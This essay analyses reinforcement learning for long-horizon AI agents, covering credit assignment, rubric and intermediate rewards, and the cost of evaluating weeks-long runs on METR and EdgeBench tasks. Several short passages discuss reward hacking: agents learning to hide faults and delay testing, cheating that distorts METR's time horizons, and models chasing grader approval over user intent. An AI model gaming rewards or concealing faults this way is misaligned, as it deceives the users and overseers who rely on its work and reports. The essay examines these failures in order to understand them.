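The shortage of information may also worsen as tasks lengthen. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from letting a finished model use 100 times as much. Episodes that grow longer during training could help explain this difference, because the information per unit of computation would keep falling. A fixed shortage couldn't explain it, because it would multiply the computation needed for every gain by the same amount.

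### When a whole group fails

Policy gradients are weight updates of the kind described earlier, which favour what the model did in successful attempts. Language-model developers often use a group-based version, of which the best known is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares the results. Each attempt gets a relative advantage:

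$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If two of four attempts pass, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1.

If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt passes, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%.

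| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 that teach nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | Almost none |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

At a 1% success rate, a developer needs about 108 attempts to get one useful group. If each attempt includes two of the 12-hour experiments priced earlier, that group costs more than $40,000, nearly all of it for experiments.

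Even the useful groups are unreliable at this success rate, because 93% of them contain only one success. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. If the successful agent was lucky or cheated, the update still strongly reinforces whatever it did.

### Why long episodes make noisy updates

The relative advantage belongs to a whole attempt, but the training software has to adjust the probability of each action. In the simplest version, it gives every action the same advantage:

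$$g = \sum_i A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t})$$

Here $g$ is the update to the model's weights, $T$ is the number of actions in an attempt, and $\nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t})$ is the change in the weights that would make action $t$ of attempt $i$ more likely.

Suppose only one of the $T$ actions affects the result. Its contribution to the update is the same size however long the episode is, while every other action adds noise. This noise partly cancels, so its total grows with the square root of $T$. Going from 100 actions to 10,000 makes the noise ten times as large, and averaging it out takes 100 times as many episodes. Each episode also has 100 times as many actions, so the total number of actions needed rises about 10,000-fold. In most real projects many actions affect the result, so the total should rise less steeply.

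*GRPO* has a further problem in long episodes, according to *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). It compares every action with the average result from the start of the task, although the agent's chance of success changes during the task. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success at the start, works well for 30 hours and raises this to 90%, then deletes its results and fails. The update makes all its actions less likely, including the 30 hours of good work. Over many episodes, good work still appears more often in successes than in failures, but a developer may not be able to afford many 30-hour episodes.

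### Making tasks harder in stages

A developer can avoid many wasted groups by starting with tasks that the model completes about half the time and making them harder as it improves. Dwarkesh notes that such a curriculum matters little in pretraining but is often essential in reinforcement learning. Playing games against a copy of itself adjusts the difficulty automatically, since the opponent is always about as good as the model.

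In an invented example, an agent completes each stage of a project 90% of the time. It completes seven stages in a row 48% of the time, but 44 stages only 1% of the time. Each attempt provides almost one bit of information on the seven-stage task and about 0.08 bits on the 44-stage task, so the shorter task provides about 80 times as much information per stage. Once the agent completes each stage 98% of the time, it has a 50% chance of completing 34 in a row, so the developer can lengthen the task.

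The *h1* and *Long-MDR* experiments described earlier both lengthened training tasks in stages. The main weakness of this approach is that an agent may learn habits that work only on short tasks. Such a curriculum also needs tasks at many levels of difficulty, which are easier to make by chaining maths problems than by shortening a research project.

### Rewards for apparent progress

Intermediate rewards give the model more to learn from, but they can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each completed experiment. An agent that runs five useful experiments and finds the answer gets 1.5 points, while one that runs 30 pointless experiments and finds nothing gets 3.

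Rewarding changes in the estimated chance of success is safer, because a model gains nothing by raising the estimate and then letting it fall back. If the estimate goes from 20% to 50%, falls to 40% and then rises to 90%, the rewards are 30, −10 and 50 points, which add up to the overall gain of 70. When the task ends, the estimate becomes 100% for a pass or 0% for a failure, so the rewards in this example total 80 points for a pass and −20 for a failure, whatever the estimates were in between.

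Wrong estimates can still give credit to the wrong actions. Suppose an agent hides a fault in its program and its estimated chance of success rises from 40% to 90%. It then runs a thorough test, which exposes the fault, and the estimate falls to 10%. If each action gets credit only for the change that follows it, the agent gains 50 points for hiding the fault and loses 80 for running the test. An agent trained this way could learn to put off testing.

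The estimates usually come from another model, called a critic or value function. A developer can also use it to save computation by abandoning episodes that have become very unlikely to succeed. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes one example, AgentPRM (2025), which scores each action by how promising the agent's position is and how much progress the action made.

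However, *GraphHCA* (2026) says that critics the size of a large language model are expensive to train, and especially hard to train when rewards are rare. Beren says that value functions do worse than methods like GRPO for language models. He suspects that capable models are so finely adjusted that even a small systematic error in a value function's estimates does more harm than random noise, which developers can reduce with more data.

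*GraphHCA* avoids training a critic. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to work out how much credit an action deserves:

$$\frac{P(a \mid \text{success})}{P(a)} = \frac{P(\text{success after } a)}{P(\text{success before } a)}$$

If an action raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, it is three times as common among successful attempts from that point as among all attempts. The training software therefore needs only one number for each state of the task. The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and compared success rates and the time each method spent assigning credit. HCAPO, the method from *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, took the longest to assign credit. It uses the language model to judge the steps of a finished attempt.

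In a simulated kitchen, different attempts often reach the same state, such as holding a clean cup next to the coffee machine. Two attempts at a research project almost never reach the same state, so reliably estimating each state's success rate would be much harder.

### Sharing out one reward

Other methods keep the single outcome reward but divide the credit for it unevenly. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes coarse credit for the whole episode with more precise but noisier credit for individual steps. The method sets the mixture for each step by how unlikely the model's response was. In tests on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it had the highest average success rates of the methods compared and needed almost no extra computation. However, an unlikely response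 is only a rough sign of an important decision, because an agent can confidently choose the wrong data in the first hour and spoil the project.

*Self-Credit* (2026) is designed for episodes long enough to need compaction. When the agent summarises its earlier work, it also cites the turns it considers critical. The training software compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then increases the advantage of the turns that seem to have mattered. On question answering with web search and on longer research tasks, the method beat the strongest competing methods with every model tested.

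This is a clever use of a summary that the agent has to write anyway. But the agent can't cite a mistake it never noticed, and it may learn to cite turns that look important whether or not they are. The citations add no outside evidence about whether the work is good. They use the model's existing knowledge to get more out of a single reward, so they should help least where the model's judgment is poor.

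### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric, or list of criteria, can provide more outside information than a single pass or fail. Ten yes-or-no criteria carry up to ten bits if each is as likely to be met as not and none predicts another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes SWE-TRACE, which combines rubric scores for the steps of an attempt with rules of thumb to make training on long software tasks manageable.

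More detailed scores do not necessarily teach a model more. Ord calculates that a 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Criteria for the same piece of work also tend to overlap, since a careful report is likely to meet several at once.

A rubric can also favour good presentation over correct results. Suppose eight of ten criteria concern clarity and method, and two concern whether the conclusion is right. A polished report with a wrong conclusion scores 8, while an untidy report with the right conclusion that meets only four of the clarity and method criteria scores 6. If the group contains only these two attempts, the update reinforces the wrong answer.

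Checking the conclusion would solve this, but developers use model-scored rubrics largely for work whose conclusions nobody can check automatically. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is his impression of a finished model, so it doesn't show that training on rubrics caused the problem.

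### Comparing alternatives from one point

Branching measures the value of a decision more directly. The developer saves an agent's work just before a decision, lets it continue several times with each option and compares the results. The branches share their earlier actions, so those actions add no noise to the comparison, and the developer runs them only once. *Co-Evolution* cites a 2025 method by Choudhury that uses repeated continuations like these to set targets for intermediate rewards.

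The main problem is the number of branches needed. Suppose one option leads to success 60% of the time and the other 40%. With 16 continuations of each, the 20-point difference is barely larger than its standard error of 17 points. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to 7 points, which is small enough to make the difference clear. If every continuation takes eight hours, those 200 continuations take 1,600 hours of running time for a single decision, so a developer can make such comparisons for only a few decisions in each project.

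Branching also measures an option by how well the current model can carry it out. If the current model would succeed at an ambitious research direction 5% of the time and a modest one 60%, training will favour the modest direction, even if a slightly better model could complete the ambitious one. Weighting successes by importance would help, but someone would have to judge how important each one is.

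### Research that takes months to judge

The result of a research decision sometimes becomes clear only after the agent has stopped working. For example, an agent may propose a new training method in a day, but other researchers may need six months to find out whether it works on larger models. Testing more proposals at once produces more results, but each round of learning still takes six months. Only three rounds fit between September 2026 and March 2028.

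Luck adds to the delay. If good proposals succeed 30% of the time and ordinary ones 20%, it takes about 150 of each before the difference is twice its standard error. Yet a researcher may have learned a lot about which ideas are promising after only ten projects.

Dwarkesh gives the similar example of an entrepreneur starting another company. She learned mainly from what she saw while running her last one, such as why a customer left, and very little from whether it succeeded or failed. An agent also sees a great deal in a long episode, including error messages and surprising measurements, but training on an outcome reward uses these observations only as context for the agent's actions. Training the model to predict the results of its experiments could use more of this information, without waiting for the final score. This would teach the model what tends to happen, though not directly which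 questions are worth asking.

Developers could get feedback faster by using old research. They could show a model proposals from 2023, ask it which ones succeeded and score the answers immediately. But the model may have read about the results during pretraining, and the proposals include only ideas that somebody thought worth trying. Developers could also use experts' early opinions in place of the final result, but agents might then learn to write proposals that are merely persuasive.

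Dwarkesh doubts that longer tasks with checkable answers will teach good judgment by themselves. A model rarely steps back to reconsider its whole approach, so training has few examples of this to reinforce. Simple habits that work on the training tasks appear more often, so they are rewarded more often and become even more common. Long tasks might reverse this if simple habits fail on them, but the model would still have to reconsider its approach successfully in some attempts.

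### METR's tests of judgment

If a lack of clear, fast feedback holds agents back, they should do worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR tested models on such tasks for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

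The results also show improvement in evaluation design, where METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Passing the bar evidently doesn't make a design useful to METR. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The philosophy test is poor evidence that long episodes are the problem, because scoring an argument is a short task. A developer could give feedback immediately if it had reliable scores to compare with, but experts' opinions are expensive and may conflict. The number of bits per episode matters less here than whether the reward measures the right thing. The result is also a reason to be cautious about rubrics, because a model that scores arguments worse than people do would be a weak judge of other models' arguments.

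Evaluation design fits the argument about feedback better, since a design can look sensible until someone runs it and finds that the scores mean little. But models may also do badly at it because their training data includes few detailed accounts of how evaluations fail, or because developers haven't trained them for this work. METR's own staff judged the designs, and their standards may be higher than other experts' or just different.

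Agents can also trail people when the feedback is clear. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest on which METR tested agents, every experiment gives an exact time. Yet The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a pattern in which agents do well on cheap, simple tasks but fall behind people as budgets grow. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but many were not very original. People had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so they may have done better because of which ideas they tried and how they learned from failures. Even when a task gives a clear score, the agent may not have practised this kind of research in training.

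Ease of checking also doesn't fully explain the pattern in OpenAI's workplace records. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run finished models, even though programs can test much of that code automatically. TechRadar lists software quality among the agents' weaknesses, along with research judgment and planning experiments.

The choice of benchmark tasks may also exaggerate the contrast. Naam argues that tests with mechanical scoring favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Clear-cut tasks might be easier for agents even if developers had never trained them on anything similar. But Epoch AI found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, which a constant difference in difficulty would not explain. That finding is better evidence for the importance of feedback than METR's tests are, although developers also put more effort into those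 fields.

Together, these results moderately support the view that agents learn more slowly without reliable feedback, but they give little support to the narrower claim that agents are limited by getting only one bit per long episode. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by paying experts to score several thousand short judgment tasks, such as choosing the better of two evaluation designs, and training a model on the scores. If the model then caught up with experts on new designs, that would mean it had lacked reliable scores rather than long episodes.

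## How can runs of days or weeks be evaluated?

Experts have to score short judgment tasks, but the agent finishes them quickly. To test whether an agent can do a month of work, an evaluator has to build month-long tasks, measure how long they take people, and wait for the agent to finish. METR's suite already works poorly for tasks that take a person two days.

METR noted in its February 2026 progress report that the tasks behind the original horizon estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. According to METR, the longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But the number of tasks of at least eight hours with measured human times fell from six to five.

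The larger suite was soon too easy as well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 contained that whole range, so it was unclear whether the model had already passed her year-end forecast. Cotra (2026) still concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was too low, though she doesn't take METR's estimate of 12 hours literally.

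### Estimating difficulty without human baselines

When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while testing the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR relies on an expert's value for 29% of the 228 tasks. That is about 66 tasks, including 26 of the 31 longest but only about one in five of the shorter ones.

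Estimates of how long tasks take humans matter even more for the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, but these estimates can be wrong. When METR revised its first suite, it changed the human times for 26 of the 155 tasks it kept.

Besides measuring how many hours a task takes, a human baseline also shows that a person can finish the task from the instructions alone, that the scoring program accepts a correct solution, and how much people differ. Without a baseline, an agent's failure on a 300-hour task could mean either that the task is too hard for the agent or that nobody could have passed it.

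The agents' own results can partly make up for missing baselines. Nguyen and Fithian use a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that AI $j$ passes task $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the AI's ability, $\theta_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $\beta$ sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The function $f$ converts the human time $T_i$ into difficulty. The other two terms allow a task to be easier or harder than its length suggests. $\xi_i$ is the deviation shared by the task's family of similar tasks, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the deviation specific to the task.

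METR usually assumes that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let $f$ bend and found that it is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. An AI therefore has to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bent curve also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fit.

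Suppose a model with a 40-hour horizon passes a new task a quarter of the time. If a fourfold increase in length divides the odds of success by three, as in the invented example in the first section, the new task is as hard for AI as a typical 160-hour task. A person might still finish it in 20 hours if it needs something models are bad at. The conversion also relies on $f$ staying straight at lengths where METR has almost no measured human times, and a kink like the one between 2 and 30 minutes could go unnoticed there. If the model fails all six runs that METR normally makes, its true success rate could still be anything up to 39%, so the results give only a minimum for the task's difficulty.

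### What a month-long suite would cost

A suite of 20 tasks that each take a person 160 hours, with three baselines per task, needs 9,600 hours of skilled work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $960,000. If a model passes half of the tasks, the standard error of its success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 72%. On the curve from the example above, an 11-point error changes the horizon by a factor of 1.8, which is more than three months of growth at four months per doubling.

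| Tasks | Baselines per task | Cost of baselines | Standard error at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | $960,000 | 11 points |
| 60 | 1 | $960,000 | 6.5 points |
| 80 | 3 | $3.84 million | 5.6 points |

For the same money, more tasks with fewer baselines each give a more precise success rate but a less reliable estimate of how long each task takes a person. If people typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the figure ErnestScribbler used, a single baseline is typically wrong by that factor, and the average of three by a factor of about 1.6. The table leaves out the work of designing and testing the 40 additional tasks.

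Running each task several times adds little precision. If a model always passed a third of the month-long tasks and always failed another third, as GPT-5 did near its horizon, six runs per task instead of one would lower the standard error only from 11 percentage points to 9.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite.

The costs above also hold only if every baseliner succeeds. In METR's early data, people finished only a little over 20% of 12-hour tasks. If one person in four finished a month-long task, and the others worked just as long before giving up, the baselines for the 20-task suite would cost $3.84 million. Finding baseliners may be harder than paying them, because METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and few of them can leave their jobs for a month to attempt a task.

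Evaluators also have to check what the agents did, since GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. At the token rate from the port of Bun, an agent writes about 19 million tokens in a work-month task, or roughly 14 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 950 hours to read them. Reviewers can therefore read only the passages that a program or another model picks out, and they will miss any cheating that the program or model misses.

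### Evaluations that outlast the lead

By the earlier estimate, an agent would take 27 days to complete a 910-hour research task. That is more than half the time a model typically keeps the longest horizon on METR's chart. Six models in turn had the longest horizon between August 2025 and May 2026, and they kept it for a median of 47 days, measured from the dates METR added them to the chart.

A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should need only about a day. The rest of the time goes to checks and repairs, so an evaluation with four-week runs would take five or six weeks. METR also begins with a small set of practice tasks, which it uses to choose the software that runs the agent and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. If the practice tasks took four weeks as well, the evaluation would take nine or ten weeks, and by then another model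 would probably have taken the lead.

A late result is still useful for measuring a trend, but it can't inform the decision to release the model. An evaluator could start earlier with an unfinished version, as METR did with Claude Mythos Preview, but the result might understate what the finished model can do.

### EdgeBench and progress within a run

Graded scores avoid part of this problem, because an agent earns them throughout a run. The largest such test is *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), which the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance published in July. Its 134 tasks each give an agent at least 12 hours of work. The recorded estimates of expert effort average 57.2 hours per task and go up to 320. The researchers chose tasks on which an agent could keep improving and no current agent could reach the maximum score.

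| Kind of task | Number | What agents can learn from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Development data and validation programs |
| Software engineering | 36 | Tests and measurements of speed |
| Combinatorial optimization | 19 | Local tests and scores on hidden cases |
| Professional work, such as finance and law | 19 | Rubrics and rounds of client-style comments |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | A program that checks proofs |
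| Games and simulators | 8 | Scores from each game |

An agent works in an isolated environment, where it can run its own tests as often as it likes. When it submits its work, a separate environment tests it on hidden cases and returns a score, a verdict or more detailed comments. The system also scores the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent, so researchers can see progress between submissions.

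Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. That comes to about 24,000 hours. With longer runs and other experiments, the total was roughly 38,000 hours. On single tasks, progress was irregular, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks. Averaged over all tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed a smooth curve:

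$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the running time, $S_{\max}$ is the score that the curve approaches as $t$ grows, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half of that score, and $\beta$ determines how steeply it rises. The curve has the same S-shape as METR's, but uses the agent's running time instead of the time a human needs for the task. With invented values of 60 points for $S_{\max}$, 3 hours for $t_{\text{mid}}$ and 0.8 for $\beta$, the score is 18 after 1 hour, 30 after 3 hours, 45 after 12 hours and 56 after 72 hours.

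The paper explains the S-curve by treating a task as a network of parts, in which finishing one part makes the parts connected to it easier to finish. Progress starts slowly because few finished parts are there to help, and it slows again near the end because few parts remain. In the simplest case, where every finished part helps every unfinished one equally, the rate of progress is proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of the task finished. This rate is relative to the logarithm of time, so each doubling counts equally, whether from 6 to 12 hours or from 12 to 24.

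The curve fits extremely closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. This is partly expected, because the best score so far can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. A harder test was to fit the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predict the scores up to 12 hours. The typical error was below one point out of 100 for all five models, but this extended the curve by less than one doubling of the running time, and going from 12 hours to four weeks would take nearly six doublings.

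Three other S-curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of at most 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the curve above. But their forecasts for long runs can be very different. One of them, a Weibull curve, can match the invented scores above at one, three and 12 hours, yet it levels off at 50 points, while the original curve reaches 59 after four weeks. The two would already be six points apart by 72 hours, so somewhat longer runs could help to choose between them. *EdgeBench* includes 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18, and the original type of curve fitted both. However, *EdgeBench* fitted the curve to the whole of those runs instead of predicting the later scores from the first 12 hours.

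The paper also reports that agents' speed of learning within a run has doubled about every three months since September 2025. This is close to METR's latest doubling time, but the two measure different quantities, so their agreement doesn't confirm either. The paper also found that one continuous run did better than independent restarts, which is more useful for planning evaluations. An evaluator who replaced a 12-hour run with twelve one-hour attempts would therefore underestimate the agent.

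### What partial progress can replace

To compare models, evaluators can plot partial progress over time instead of recording only a pass or fail. Two models that both fail a month-long task look the same on METR's scale, but one may have got much further. The comparison needs no human baseline, and a single 12-hour run also gives the agent's score at every earlier time.

The curve can't show whether an agent would finish a project. An average of 60 points could mean the agent completed 60% of the projects, or that it got 60% of the way through all of them and completed none. The last part may be the hardest, as with Bun, where the agents wrote the code in two days and then needed nine more to make it work. *EdgeBench* agents also get scores or comments from a reliable judge during the run. In most research, such feedback comes much later, if at all.

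Points don't convert into human time either. Even if we estimate that an expert needs 57 hours to finish a task, we don't know how far the expert would be after 12. To find out, an evaluator needs a curve of human progress over time, which public projects sometimes supply. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 documented steps since May 2024. METR's figure is 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, and a separate estimate by Claude Opus 4.6 supports it. If that figure holds on average over the whole 33-fold speedup, the record represents about 5,600 hours of human work that METR didn't have to pay for. However, few research problems have such a public record, and models may have been trained on it.

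### Milestones, short runs and records of real work

Scoring milestones makes human baselines cheaper. Suppose a 160-hour project has ten stages of 16 hours, and a person completes each stage 90% of the time. They would complete the whole project only 35% of the time, so an evaluator who discovers failures at the end pays for about 460 hours per successful baseline. If different people do the stages separately, a failure wastes only 16 hours, and completing all ten takes about 178 hours. These people could also work at the same time and finish in days.

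For agents, testing stages separately gives only slightly more precision than running whole projects. Twenty projects of ten stages each provide 200 stages, and a 90% success rate per stage has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Raising that rate to the tenth power gives an estimate for the whole project with a standard error of 8 points, compared with 11 from running the 20 projects in full. The calculation also assumes that each stage starts from correct earlier work. An agent whose subtle mistake in the second stage causes a failure in the eighth would do better on the separate stages than on the whole project. Milestones also fix the route in advance, so they suit software better than research, where a good agent might find a route that skips half of them.

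Extrapolating from shorter runs is cheaper still, but the errors grow as the predictions extend further beyond the length of those runs. The best use of a small budget is probably to predict scores from many short runs and then let a few agents continue for weeks. If their scores match the predictions, the evaluator can put more trust in extrapolation from short runs, at least for that kind of task.

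Records of real work include the unclear goals and changing plans that test suites leave out, and nobody has to set up the work for an evaluation. But they provide little information about a model before people use it. The longest tasks for which OpenAI reports success rates take four to eight hours. The human times in these records are also estimates, so the problem of missing baselines remains. Outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. Naam complains that Anthropic has released much less detail than OpenAI, and OpenAI argues that developers should have to report such measurements publicly.

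Developers could get more from these records by saving the files and instructions each project started with. When people finish a month-long project, the developer knows how long it took and can give a new model the same starting point. The human baseline would then cost little more than careful timekeeping. The people timed would already know the project, so they would finish faster than METR's baseliners would on the same work. Somebody would also have to judge whether an agent that took a different approach had done as well. Even so, this may be the only affordable way to measure how long people take on tasks that last months.
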